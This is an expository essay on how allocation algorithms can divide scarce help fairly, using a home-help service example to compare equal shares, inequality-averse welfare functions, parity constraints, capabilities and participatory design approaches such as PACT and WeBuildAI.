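So Little was wrong that nothing follows from complete ignorance, but ignorance requires equal shares only if we also assume some caution. A public service has good reason to be cautious, because under the optimistic rule it would give one user four times as many hours as the other and be unable to explain why it chose that user.

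Stewart also points out that Harsanyi's idea of impartiality resembles Lerner's of ignorance. Harsanyi described an impartial judge of incomes as someone who doesn't know their own place in society and has an equal chance of every place. Both economists turn ignorance into equal odds, but which division is better depends on what the person doesn't know. A chooser who knows that A has the 4 and B has the 2, but not which of them they will be, expects a utility of 7.07 from the 8–2 division and 6.71 from equal hours, and so will choose 8–2 if they care only about expected utility. Equal odds favour equal hours only when the uncertainty is about which user gains more from each hour.

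### Needs that only the users know

Another argument for equal shares doesn't depend on any view about probability. Users may know their own needs, but asking them won't help the service if they all want more hours and lose nothing by exaggerating. Gauthier and Laroque (2017), in *Redistribution by means of lotteries*, show that a government in this position can only divide a fixed sum equally, whatever its views about who deserves more. They credit the observation to Lerner.

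The government can escape this result by offering gambles. In Gauthier and Laroque's simplest scheme, each person chooses between a small certain tax and a random payment that is positive on average. People who strongly dislike risk pay the tax, and the others take the gamble. The government learns something about people from their choices and can move money towards the gamblers. This helps only if the government gives enough extra weight to people who don't mind risk. Gauthier and Laroque prove that a purely utilitarian government can't gain from small lotteries of this kind.

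Such a scheme couldn't tell A from B, because they have the same preferences between gambles. The accuracy auctions described earlier avoid this problem by charging for high bids, and a checked medical assessment avoids it because it doesn't rely on the user's word. Without either, equal shares may be the only division of hours the service can sustain, even if it would prefer to give one group more.

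### Places, thresholds and travel

Many algorithms allocate things that can't be divided, such as a bed in a shelter or a place on a care program, and weak evidence then has a larger effect. If the service is 51% sure that the first user has the 4, the best division of 10 hours gives that user about 5 hours and 4 minutes. But if it has only a single one-hour visit, the expected benefit is 3.02 for the first user and 2.98 for the second, so maximising the expected sum gives the first user the whole visit. A program that ranks applicants and fills places from the top makes the same all-or-nothing choice for every applicant near the cutoff.

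An equal chance of a place is the closest thing to an equal share of it, but the case for a lottery comes from Diamond's concern for fair chances, not from Lerner's theorem. Stewart mentions a theory by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal in which society strictly prefers the even draw in Diamond's case, but the theory has to relax expected utility theory for social choices.

Equal shares can also fail badly if small amounts do no good. *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes* (Tesfatsion, 1985) treats need as the amount a person must exceed to stay alive. If two people share one unit of food and each needs more than half to survive, equal shares leave both with a utility of zero, while giving everything to either one produces a larger total. Fifteen minutes of home help each may be similarly useless to forty people who can't get out of bed alone.

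Maximising total utility can let someone die even when the planner knows everyone's needs. Suppose two people share one unit of food. The first needs none of it to survive, the second needs 0.3, and each person's utility is 1 − e^(−s), where s is what they receive beyond their need. Meeting the second person's need and dividing the rest equally gives a total of 0.59. Giving the whole unit to the first person gives 0.63, but the second person dies. Tesfatsion concludes that a right to subsistence has to come before maximising total utility. Once everyone's survival is secured, if the planner doesn't know people's tastes, dividing what is left equally gives the highest expected total.

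She gets a more favourable result if the threshold is a poverty line, so that a person below it still benefits from every extra bit of help and returns diminish throughout. Equal shares then maximise expected welfare even when the planner doesn't know people's needs, as long as any pattern of needs is as likely as the same pattern with the people swapped around. Designers who want to use Lerner's argument therefore need to know roughly how benefits grow with the amount of help, even if they know nothing about individual users.

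They also have to know whether the division changes the total. Lerner accepted that equal incomes might weaken the incentive to produce, and wrote that equality "would have to compromise" with incentives. Friedman suggested that spreading resources more evenly, for example through training or inheritance taxes, might do less damage than redistributing income directly. In a home-help service, travel is more likely to reduce the total. If reaching each user takes one of the 10 paid hours, visiting both leaves 4 hours each and an expected total of 12, while visiting only one leaves 9 hours and an expected total of 9. If each journey takes 4 hours, the expected total is 6 for visiting both and 7.35 for visiting one. Visiting only one gives the higher expected total when each journey takes more than 3 hours and 20 minutes. Lerner's theorem can't settle such cases alone because, as *Generalized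 Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) notes, his approach compares only divisions with the same average share.

Helping one person may also affect others. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, praised Lerner's proof as elegant but complained that it treated each consumer's satisfaction as independent of everyone else's. A man who improves his house may please his neighbours, and one who shows off a diamond ring may make them miserable. Such envy would usually strengthen the case for equal shares. But if A lives with a sister, an hour of cleaning at their address helps two people, and the service may well know that even if it knows neither multiplier.

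### Evidence that points the wrong way

The 6.6–3.4 division was best because the service's 75% figure was correct. But the figure might come from a log of requests, and the first user might have asked for more visits because the second couldn't get through on the phone. If the log is no evidence of who benefits more, the true chance that the first user has the 4 is 50%, and the division has an expected total of 13.23, 0.18 below equal shares. If the second user is in fact 75% likely to have the 4, the expected total is 12.87, 0.55 below equal shares. When the 75% figure is correct, the division gains only 0.19 over equal shares. It beats equal shares only if the first user's true chance of having the 4 is above about 62%.

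If errors like this were correlated with disadvantage across many users, as they were with the hospital software, the service would systematically give more hours to people who benefit less from them. The covariance between multipliers and hours would be negative, and the total would fall further below the equal-shares total than if the service handed out the same unequal hours at random. Equal shares avoid this loss because they use no evidence about individuals. But this applies only to people on the service's list, and someone who couldn't get through on the phone may not be on it.

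## The case for welfare functions that count inequality

Equal hours still leave B with half of A's utility. If the service knows this and thinks it matters, it has a reason to give B more than 5 hours, but only adding up utilities leaves that reason out. One remedy is to keep the utilities but have the algorithm give more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

### Inequality aversion

The best-known rules of this kind belong to a single family, which Chen and Hooker call alpha fairness. If g is the degree of inequality aversion, the social welfare function is

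W = (u₁^(1−g) + u₂^(1−g) + … + uₙ^(1−g)) / (1 − g),

except that when g is exactly 1, W is the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. With g = 0, this is the utilitarian sum. With g = 1, it ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of everyone's utilities, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Economists call this product Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, and engineers often use it to share capacity in telecommunications networks. As g grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

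An extra unit of utility for someone who already has u adds u^(−g) to the score. If A has twice as much utility as B, an extra unit for B therefore counts 2^g times as much as one for A. The two units count equally when g is 0, and B's counts twice as much when g is 1 and four times as much when g is 2.

With 5 hours each, A has twice B's utility, and an extra hour would raise A's utility by twice as much as B's. At g = 1, these two facts cancel out, so equal hours are best. A should get more hours than B if g is lower, and fewer if it is higher. For these two users, the best ratio of A's hours to B's is 4^((1−g)/(1+g)).

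| Inequality aversion | Hours for A and B | A's utility | B's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 (the sum) | 8.0 and 2.0 | 11.31 | 2.83 | 14.14 |
| g = 0.5 | 6.1 and 3.9 | 9.91 | 3.93 | 13.84 |
| g = 1 (Nash welfare) | 5.0 and 5.0 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| g = 2 | 3.9 and 6.1 | 7.86 | 4.95 | 12.82 |
| Maximin | 2.0 and 8.0 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 11.31 |

Maximizing Nash welfare splits the hours equally whatever the two multipliers are. If A gets x hours, the product of the utilities is 4√x × 2√(10 − x), or 8√(x(10 − x)). The multipliers affect only the 8 in front, so the product is always highest at x = 5. Lerner's argument for equal division assumes the planner doesn't know who benefits more, but maximizing Nash welfare gives the same division even when the planner knows exactly.

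### Reasons to give the worse off more weight

The first reason is prioritarianism, which these weights express numerically. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* shows how it differs from a dislike of inequality itself, using imaginary prediction models that affect five people. One model gives everyone a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure of inequality alone favours the first model, although four of the five people do better under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02. With g = 0.5, the second model scores as well as giving everyone 0.992, well above the first model's 0.8. The first model scores higher only if g is above about 65, or under maximin, which compares only the lowest benefits.

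The model's equally distributed equivalent is 0.992, the level of utility that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everybody had it. The economist Anthony Atkinson measured inequality by how far this equivalent falls below the average. When A and B get 5 hours each, their average utility is 6.71. The equivalent is 6.32 with g = 1, about 6% below the average, and 5.96 with g = 2, about 11% below.

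The transfer principle is a second reason, since every function in the family with g above 0 satisfies its strict version. Other functions do this too, but a theorem by Gerard Debreu and William Gorman narrows the choice. Suppose the ranking is continuous and meets four conditions:

- If everyone is better off, the score is higher.
- It makes no difference who has which utility.
- People whose utility stays the same don't affect the comparison.
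- Multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.

The ranking must then match a member of the family, extended to allow negative values of g. The transfer principle rules out every g of 0 or below, so anyone who accepts all these conditions only has to choose a positive value for g.

The third argument uses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* asks developers to judge a model as if they could turn out to be any of the people it affects. A cautious person in that position would worry about ending up with a low benefit. Rawls himself defended the difference principle, which Chen and Hooker describe as allowing inequality only where it is needed to improve the position of the worst off. They treat maximin as the principle's mathematical form.

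Harsanyi's impartial chooser also doesn't know who they will be, yet ends up with the sum. The results differ partly because the numbers mean different things. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* starts with benefits, such as the salary that a model predicts for someone compared with the salary they deserve. It turns each benefit into a utility with a curve that flattens out, then averages the utilities, which a utilitarian could also do. In the home-help example, the square root already flattens the curve, so applying g to the results bends it a second time. If the utilities already reflect people's caution about gambles, as they do in Harsanyi's theorem, caution can't justify the second bend, and the argument for it has to rest on priority for the worse off.

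### Ranks and thresholds

A designer can also weight people by their position in the ranking. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, leads to a rule of this kind. Chen and Hooker use 1 minus the coefficient as a score for equality, and multiplying that score by average utility gives

W = ((2n − 1) × lowest utility + (2n − 3) × second lowest + … + 1 × highest) / n².

With two users, the worse-off person's utility counts three times as much as the other's. The best division of the 10 hours is then about 3.1 for A and 6.9 for B, which gives them utilities of 7.02 and 5.26, respectively. B's triple weight doesn't depend on how far behind B is. Another rank-based rule gives equal weight to everyone in the worst-off tenth and no weight to anyone else.

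These rules break the third condition, because the utility of people whom a decision doesn't affect can change which option is best. Suppose a service has three users and can give the first two users utilities of either 1 and 9 or 3 and 4. The Gini rule favours 3 and 4 if the third user has 0, but 1 and 9 if the third has 10. Someone who thinks relative position matters may find this reasonable, but it makes the decision harder to explain to the two people it affects.

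Chen and Hooker also discuss using a threshold, Δ, in place of g. Anyone whose utility is within Δ of the lowest counts as disadvantaged, and the function treats them all as if they had the lowest utility. Setting Δ to 0 gives the sum, and a very large Δ gives maximin. Chen and Hooker think Δ may be easier to interpret than g, since it is the gap in utility within which people count as disadvantaged. But small changes in Δ can have large effects. In the home-help example, the best division is 8 hours for A and 2 for B if Δ is below 2.83, and 2 for A and 8 for B if it is above. No value of Δ gives a division between these two. The function also ignores improvements for disadvantaged people other than the worst off. Chen and Hooker address this in later work by raising the lowest utility first, then the second lowest, and so on.

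### Parity constraints and welfare floors

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning limits the gap between groups without measuring anyone's welfare. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, examined how such limits affect the groups. Their classifier draws a boundary between people who get a favourable decision and people who don't, and a constraint limits how closely a person's distance from the boundary can be related to their group. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who got a favourable decision.

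Tightening the constraint had no consistent effect on welfare. Some changes made the classifier fit its data less well without changing any decisions. Hu and Chen also prove that a stricter constraint can leave both groups and the developer worse off, and they found such cases in Adult, a standard dataset on income, with women and men as the groups. A designer who always prefers the classifier with the smaller fairness gap will therefore sometimes reject an alternative that is better for everyone involved.

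This can happen because lowering the higher group's rate closes a gap just as raising the lower group's does. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 50% of another. Approving 45% of both would satisfy a strict parity rule. Every inequality-averse welfare function in this family would prefer the original rates, because its score rises whenever everyone is better off. Ben-Porat and colleagues traced the harm from a protective rule to mistaken utilities, but here a rule can do harm even if the designer's measure of welfare is right. Treating approval as a benefit is a crude measure, however, since a loan may be bad for a borrower who later defaults.

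*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* proposes setting a minimum level of welfare as an alternative. Its method looks for the most accurate model whose average utility, after the flattening curve is applied, meets that minimum. The researchers tested this on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, and on data about crime rates in American communities. Raising the minimum consistently reduced inequality in benefits. It also narrowed the differences between groups' error rates. Accuracy fell more as the minimum rose and as risk aversion increased.

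The floor worked largely by making predictions more favourable for everyone, and at high levels almost every defendant got the favourable label. A program can give everyone a favourable label because labels aren't scarce, but the home-help service can't meet a higher floor by adding an eleventh hour. The researchers also chose the benefit values themselves. In the COMPAS test, a person got 0 for a wrongly unfavourable prediction, 1 for a correct one and 1.5 for a wrongly favourable one. Correctly predicting that someone would reoffend therefore counted as benefiting them as much as correctly predicting that they wouldn't.

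### Dividing loans and choosing questions

Chen and Hooker compared several welfare functions for dividing a fixed loan budget among 200 applicants. They used a German dataset of 1,000 people with good or bad credit and trained a model to predict repayment. An applicant's utility was the size of the loan multiplied by the predicted chance of repaying it. Maximising total utility favoured applicants over 35, who more often had good credit. Maximising Nash welfare divided the money more evenly between the age groups but approved a smaller share of the total amount requested.

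The repayment predictions do not affect the Nash division. If p is the chance of repayment and d is the loan, then log(p × d) = log p + log d, and log p is the same whatever the bank decides, so the best division depends only on how much people asked for and how much money there is. This protects applicants from biased predictions, but it also means that accurate ones have no influence. Maximin favours larger loans for people who are less likely to repay, to make up for their lower chance of benefiting. The model treats a loan that ends in default as worth nothing to the borrower, although Chen and Hooker themselves call defaults devastating for home buyers. With more realistic utilities, concern for the worst off might mean lending these people less.

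A newer method applies inequality aversion to the choice of what to ask people. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization*, consider a health system limited to a short questionnaire or set of tests for several different populations. Their program, PopFS, picks one set of questions for all the populations, and each population gets its own model trained on the answers. A population's utility is how much its model improves on predicting the same result for everybody. PopFS combines these utilities using a family of functions equivalent to the one above, so its users can set the degree of inequality aversion.

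In a study that estimated current COVID-19 levels in 43 states, changing this setting improved results for the least-served states by up to 40% without reducing overall performance. This is encouraging for services like home help, where an assessment form may suit the typical user but miss what matters to others. But 40% is the best case, and better predictions help people only if someone acts on them. PopFS also sets a small positive minimum on every utility to keep the formula from breaking down at zero. As a result, it treats a population whose predictions get worse the same as one whose predictions stay the same.

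### Adding up harms

Machine-learning programs usually minimise errors, so a designer who wants to use a welfare function has to turn errors into benefits first. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, argues that there is no neutral way to do this and proposes combining the harms directly. He calls the result "malfare". For k groups of equal weight with average losses r₁ to rₖ, it is

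M = ((r₁^p + r₂^p + … + rₖ^p) / k)^(1/p), with p at least 1.

With p = 1, M is the average loss. A higher p gives more weight to the groups with the largest losses, and as p grows without limit, M approaches the loss of the worst-served group.

Minimising malfare can give a different answer from maximising welfare. Suppose one model makes errors for 1% of one group and 20% of another, and a second model makes errors for 12% of both. The first model's accuracy is then 99% and 80%, and the second's is 88% for both groups. The first model has higher Nash welfare, since 0.99 × 0.80 is more than 0.88 × 0.88. With p = 2, however, its malfare is about 14.2%, compared with 12% for the second, so the second is better by that measure. Both rules are averse to inequality, but the relative gap between the groups is much smaller in accuracy, where 99% is only about a quarter more than 80%, than in errors,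 where 20% is twenty times 1%. A designer who looks only at accuracy may therefore overlook a large inequality in error rates.

Malfare is also easier to estimate. If the designer misjudges every group's loss by at most 0.01, malfare is off by at most 0.01, whatever p is. Nash welfare can magnify such errors. The geometric mean ranks outcomes as the product does, and for two groups with utilities of 0 and 1 it is 0. If the first utility is really 0.01, the mean is 0.1. Cousins derives a limit on the error that sampling introduces into malfare. With 1,000 people sampled from each of two groups, the estimated malfare of a given model is within about 4.7 percentage points of the true figure with 95% confidence. These guarantees cover the sampling but not the choice of what to count as a loss.

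### When the designer misreads the users

All these rules can only be applied if we know who is worse off. Suppose the home-help service swaps the two users' multipliers, so that it uses 2 for A and 4 for B.

| Inequality aversion | B's utility if the service is right | Hours for A and B after the swap | B's utility after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 (the sum) | 2.83 | 2.0 and 8.0 | 5.66 |
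| g = 1 (Nash welfare) | 4.47 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 4.47 |
| g = 2 | 4.95 | 6.1 and 3.9 | 3.93 |
| Maximin | 5.66 | 8.0 and 2.0 | 2.83 |

Under maximin, the mistaken service gives A 8 hours, the same division a well-informed utilitarian would choose. This leaves B at 2.83, whereas equal shares would have given B 4.47. The swap does more harm to B as the service puts more weight on the worst off.

Compared with equal hours, giving 2 hours to A and 8 to B raises the lowest utility by 1.18 if the service has identified the users correctly and reduces it by 1.64 if it has them the wrong way round. Under maximin, the service therefore needs at least a 58% chance of being right for this split to raise the expected lowest utility. At a chance of two thirds, the split is already the best division by that standard. A service that maximises the expected sum would instead move towards 8 hours for A and 2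 for B, but would go only part of the way even at a 75% chance of being right. A strongly inequality-averse program can make a large change on fairly weak evidence.

Systematic errors tend to bias these rules in a predictable direction. The hospital software made Black patients look healthier than they were, so a maximin rule using its scores would also have given them too little priority. Random errors mostly cancel out in a sum, but they can cause a maximin rule to help the wrong person. If 1,000 users all have a utility of 50, measured with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, the measured average will usually be within 1 of the true figure. The lowest measured utility will be around 18, and a maximin program will direct its help to the user with that score, who is no worse off than anybody else.

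Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews research on using data to choose who gets a policy. The standard method he describes picks the rule with the highest estimated average outcome. But he also covers work by Yamin (2026) on dividing a budget among poor households when the planner has only noisy estimates of their poverty gaps (how far each household is below the poverty line). Yamin proves that treating the estimates as true is a dominated strategy, meaning that some other rule never does worse in expectation and sometimes does better. Yamin's rule first moves each estimate towards what is typical for the population. For example, if poverty gaps average $500, and the true gaps and the measurement errors are normally distributed with the same spread, a household with an estimated gap of $800 has an expected gap of $650. The rule did considerably better in simulations,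 but it can't be expected to correct an error that affects a whole group in the same direction unless someone has evidence of that error.

A single bad record can do even more damage. If one person has a welfare score of 0, both the product of all scores and the lowest score are 0, whatever the other scores are. Suppose 1,000 people have scores of 0.5 and a clerk records one of them as 0. The average falls by only 0.0005, but every plan that leaves that record at 0 now has a Nash score of 0, so the program can't use the score to compare those plans. Jacobsen and Kohli chose the sum for their model partly to avoid this sensitivity, because protecting privacy meant that changing one person's data could have only a slight effect on what everyone else receives.

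This breakdown occurs only when g is 1 or more. At g = 0.5, a score of 0 adds nothing to the total. Rank-based rules also limit the effect of errors, since misreading one person changes the Gini-based score by less than twice as much as it changes the average. A designer who wants to count inequality but distrusts the data has a good reason to prefer these milder rules to maximin.

Nash welfare was unaffected by the swap, but it depends on what the designer treats as zero. In the example, both users have a utility of 0 without help, so utility measures only what the service adds to their lives. If each user also has a utility of 10 from everything else, such as family, income and health, maximizing Nash welfare gives A about 6.5 hours and B about 3.5. Maximizing the sum still gives them 8 and 2, because adding a constant to everyone's utility doesn't change which split has the highest total.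 Concern for people who are badly off presumably applies to their lives as a whole, which a home-help service knows much less about than it does about its own visits.

### The cost in total benefit and the choice of g

Utilitarians object that inequality aversion throws away benefits that people could have had. Giving A 2 hours and B 8, instead of the reverse, raises B's utility by 2.83 but lowers A's by 5.66. A's loss can exceed B's gain by far more. If B's multiplier were 0.1, so that help did B almost no good, maximin would give B nearly all of the 10 hours and leave A with about 22 seconds. Compared with equal hours, B's utility would rise from 0.22 to 0.32, and A's would fall from 8.94 to 0.32. Even with g = 2, B would get 9.2 hours.

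This objection is strong against maximin but much weaker against a low g. With g = 0.5 and the original multipliers, total utility falls by 0.30 from 14.14, about 2%, while B's utility rises from 2.83 to 3.93. A utilitarian will still ask why A should lose 1.40 so that B can gain 1.10. A prioritarian will answer that B has much less to begin with. Their disagreement can't be settled mathematically.

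Someone therefore has to choose g. Chen and Hooker count it as an advantage that a welfare function requires its designer to openly justify how it balances equality against total benefit, but they don't say who should have the authority to choose. A city council could discuss the choice by asking how many units of benefit, at most, a person should give up so that someone with half their utility can gain one. The answer is 2^g, so a limit of two units means g is 1. The council could also compare the divisions that several values of g produce before it chooses.

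A council could also infer the weights from decisions the service already makes. Hu and Chen show that any set of decisions by a classifier is the best one for some set of weights on people's utilities, and that a person's implied weight is inversely proportional to how much they would gain from more of the resource. With equal hours, A would gain twice as much as B from an extra hour, so the service acts as if B's utility counted double. But the service may have divided the hours equally because it believed both multipliers were 3, in which case it meant to give A and B the same weight. A council that copied the implied weights would then adopt a policy of counting B's utility double because the service was mistaken about its users.

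## The case for needs and capabilities defined with the users

Every remedy so far gives the home-help service one utility for A and one for B, and the dispute is about how to estimate or combine those numbers. Other critics think utility is the wrong thing to measure. If B has gone without proper help for years and says life is fine, the service can record that answer accurately, give it any weight it likes, and still miss what B needs. These critics would look at what B is able to do and let B help decide which abilities matter.

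### What people can do and be

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this view, known as the capabilities approach. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being clean, being well fed or seeing friends. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who fasts and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the first could eat. B may stay at home because B likes it there or because B can't get down the stairs, and a record of outings would look the same either way. On this view, a person is in need, in the sense of being badly off, if they lack the opportunities that an adequate life requires.

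The same resource gives different people different opportunities because of conversion factors, which include a person's body, skills and surroundings. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, describe capabilities as depending on personal characteristics, external resources and the wider material and social environment. In the home-help example, the multipliers of 4 and 2 reflect conversion factors. B's multiplier is lower partly because the helper spends so much of each visit on lifting.

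A hoist could change that. Suppose it costs as much as 2 of the 10 hours and raises B's multiplier from 2 to 3. With 4 hours each, A's utility is 8 and B's is 6, for a total of 14. Without the hoist, 5 hours each gave them 8.94 and 4.47, for a total of 13.42. A utilitarian who was dividing the hours equally would buy the hoist too, but only if it were among the options, and a program that can vary only the hours does not include it.

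### Satisfaction and low expectations

People often adjust what they want to what they can get, and philosophers call these adjusted wants adaptive preferences. Sen raised the problem in the same lecture as his disability argument. He imagined a disabled person who has no less utility than others, perhaps because of a cheerful temperament or low aspirations, and thought this person still had a claim to help.

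Suppose the service asks its users to rate their satisfaction out of 10. A, who is used to going out every day, answers 6. B, who stopped expecting to leave the flat years ago, answers 8. A welfare function that favours the worse off would then move hours from B to A. Surveying more people wouldn't average out the error, because it correlates with disadvantage. An incentive to be honest wouldn't help either, because B isn't lying. Bondi and colleagues similarly object to relying on people's preferences because the same people might want different things in better circumstances.

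The danger is paternalism. If the service can set aside B's statement that life is fine, it can set aside anything B says. B may also be right. An outsider who assumes that a disabled person can't be content may be making the same kind of mistake as the people who misjudged what benefit claimants wanted.

Measuring opportunities is a partial answer, because the service can make it possible for B to go out without overruling B if B prefers to stay at home. But if the service reserves two hours a week for B's outings, A can't have those hours, even if B never goes out.

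### Which capabilities, and how much each counts

Nussbaum proposes a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily integrity and control over one's environment. Sen prefers to leave the choice to public discussion, and Bondi and colleagues agree that the community should choose. A fixed list protects people who have learned to expect little, but whoever writes it imposes a view of the good life on everyone else. Discussion gives people more control, though B may not ask for outings if nobody in B's position has ever had them.

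Even an agreed list of capabilities leaves open how much each one counts. Suppose one plan would let B wash on five days a week and go out on one, and another would let B do each on three days. The second plan is better only if an outing is worth more than a wash. No weights are needed when one plan is at least as good for every capability, but with a fixed budget that will be rare. Weighting capabilities equally is also a choice. The United Nations Human Development Index, which the capabilities approach inspired, gives equal weight to health, education and income.

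This is a serious objection to using capabilities in an algorithm, because the algorithm has to rank the plans. It is a weaker reason to go back to utility, because giving B a single utility also requires weighing washing against going out. The designer makes that judgement inside the formula, where B can't see it or object to it.

Bondi and colleagues suggest looking for "fertile" functionings, a term from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit for functionings that tend to secure others. Learning to read, for example, can help someone find work and meet people. This gives designers a sensible place to start, but it doesn't help them choose between two capabilities when neither helps secure others.

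### The PACT framework

Bondi and colleagues apply these ideas to "AI for social good", the usual name for projects that use AI on problems such as disease and poverty. They object to judging such projects by total utility because maximising a total can favour the majority, much as a classifier trained mostly on one group learns to suit that group. It can also hide serious conflicts between values. A contact-tracing app in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, could protect public health but threaten privacy, and whether it raised total utility depended on which freedoms people were willing to give up. They argue that requiring only a net improvement over the present doesn't help, because a project can pass that test while violating some people's rights or making inequality worse.

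The complaint about majorities applies most strongly to accuracy, which counts each person as at most one correct prediction. A true sum of utilities is less open to it, because a grave harm to a few people can outweigh small benefits to many. The complaints about rights and inequality apply to any sum.

Their alternative is PACT, the Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies. The designers and their first partners identify everyone the project will affect and try to bring in at least one member of every group. Together they choose the capabilities to work towards before anyone settles on a technique. Community members stay involved while the team builds the system, judge whether it has improved the capabilities they chose, and can end the project.

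The framework includes questions for designers to work through with the community. Bondi and colleagues worded them to avoid yes-or-no answers, because they worry that a checklist would give projects an easy seal of approval. The table lists some of the questions in paraphrase, with invented examples from home help.

| Question | What it could bring up in the home-help service |
|---|---|
| How do we identify the people affected, and who represents marginalised groups? | Some people never got through on the phone |
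| How will the work continue, and how could the partnership end? | Funding may stop after a year |
| What do people receive for their time? | B has to pay for transport to meetings |
| What do the most vulnerable people want to be able to do first? | B wants to leave the flat more than to have a clean kitchen |
| How closely do the project's values match the community's? | The city wants shorter visits, and users want the same helper each time |
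| Which other capabilities does the system affect? | A new morning visit makes B miss a class |

Answering the last question requires separate results for each group. Bondi and colleagues give the example of American employment in December 2020, when the economy lost 140,000 jobs overall, but women lost 156,000 and men gained 16,000.

As evidence that consultation works, they describe two workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai, which some of them helped organise. Health officials, charities, industry experts and researchers quickly identified needs that the AI researchers would have missed. But the participants they list don't include patients, so even supporters of the framework can find it hard to reach the people a problem affects most. They also admit that capabilities are difficult to measure, and they don't settle how to do it.

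### Who defines the problem

People often choose which problem to solve before they consult anyone. *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) gives the example of "the drug problem", which could mean that people take drugs, that dealers sell them, that users commit crimes, become homeless or die early, or, to someone in withdrawal, that there aren't enough drugs available. Each definition leads to a different objective. A police department that wants more arrests might use software to decide where to patrol. Researchers who defined the problem as death found that prisoners with an addiction were especially likely to die of an overdose soon after release. They handed out emergency kits with an antidote, and deaths fell significantly.

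Berendt reviewed 99 papers, abstracts and slide presentations from four conferences on AI or data science "for good", 56 of them from a United Nations summit. She checked whether they explicitly addressed four questions: what the problem is, who defines it, what role knowledge plays, and what side effects the project may have. She concluded that people in the field don't ask these questions enough. Most contributions started from a problem to solve, and health was the most common subject. The initiatives behind the conferences often defined social good by listing subjects such as health and education, or by naming governments and charities as partners. Berendt notes that these partners are likely to set the goals and control the data.

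The review was exploratory, and a team may consult people without mentioning it in a slide presentation, so the review is better evidence of what researchers think worth reporting than of how often they consult. Berendt also warns that teams must still turn a social problem into a formal one after consulting people. To do that, someone has to decide what the program will maximise.

### Models that vote on food donations

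Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), had the people involved in a service do this themselves. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and caterers. Its staff choose an organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. Staff often chose for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Choosing the nearest organisation saves driving, but it tends to favour wealthier areas because many donors are there.

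The study began with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The descriptions gave facts such as travel time, local poverty, access to fresh food and the date of the last donation. From these choices, a program learned how much weight the participant gave to each fact, so that

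score of a recipient = weight₁ × fact₁ + weight₂ × fact₂ + …

Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed all the sessions, ten preferred the learned model to their own rule. A man from one recipient organisation kept his rule, which matched 76% of his choices compared with 90% for the learned model, because he thought that policy should follow principles. A staff member's priorities depended on how the researchers asked about them. She favoured poor areas when she wrote a rule but short journeys when she compared pairs.

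For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives a recipient in position k out of m a score of m − k and adds up the scores. A staff member sees the top twelve and makes the final choice. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

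Lee and colleagues tested the result by simulating 1,760 donations from 2018. In the table, a Gini coefficient of 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations, and 100 means one organisation gets them all.

| | Staff decisions | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations with the fewest donations | about 5% | about 20% |
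| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

More equal donations therefore didn't require longer journeys. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini coefficient of 32, so much of the improvement in equality could come from dropping the staff's habits. The simulation also didn't test an algorithm that designers wrote alone, so it is hard to tell how much the participants contributed. The coefficient counts donations per organisation, but one participating organisation served 20 people a month and another served 500, so equal donations could mean very unequal amounts of food per person.

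Taking part did let volunteers correct one mistaken belief. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some gave as much weight to the recipients' needs. The people who eat the food had no such chance. Lee and colleagues relied on recipient organisations to speak for them, partly because the charity had no contact details for them and they rarely knew how the service worked. All but one of the participants were white. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more widely, but that would still leave out people who don't have time to take part.

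The process took four or five sessions per person over a year, and eight participants dropped out. That is a lot of work for 23 models, but the models can then vote on every later donation. A service with 10 hours to give has much less to gain. If it spent one of those hours talking with each of its two users, it would have only 8 left.

The Borda rule also relies on a sum, but of votes rather than utilities. It avoids comparing utilities between people, but each step in a ranking counts the same whether it separates a full meal from no meal or a ten-minute drive from a twelve-minute one. In a choice between two recipients, the charity's staff would win with the support of any one other group, if each group voted as a bloc. Recipient organisations, the only group speaking directly for hungry people, could lose every such vote.

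### Reporting a dislike of inequality

Another method lets people influence the objective without going to meetings. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (2024), propose that users report how much they dislike inequality as well as how much they value the things on offer. If uᵢ is the utility person i gets from their own share, the designer replaces it with

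vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − βᵢ × (average amount by which others are behind i).

Both averages are over everyone else, but one counts anyone who isn't ahead as zero and the other counts anyone who isn't behind as zero. A person with a high α minds having less than others, and a person with a high β minds having more. The designer then maximises the sum of the v's.

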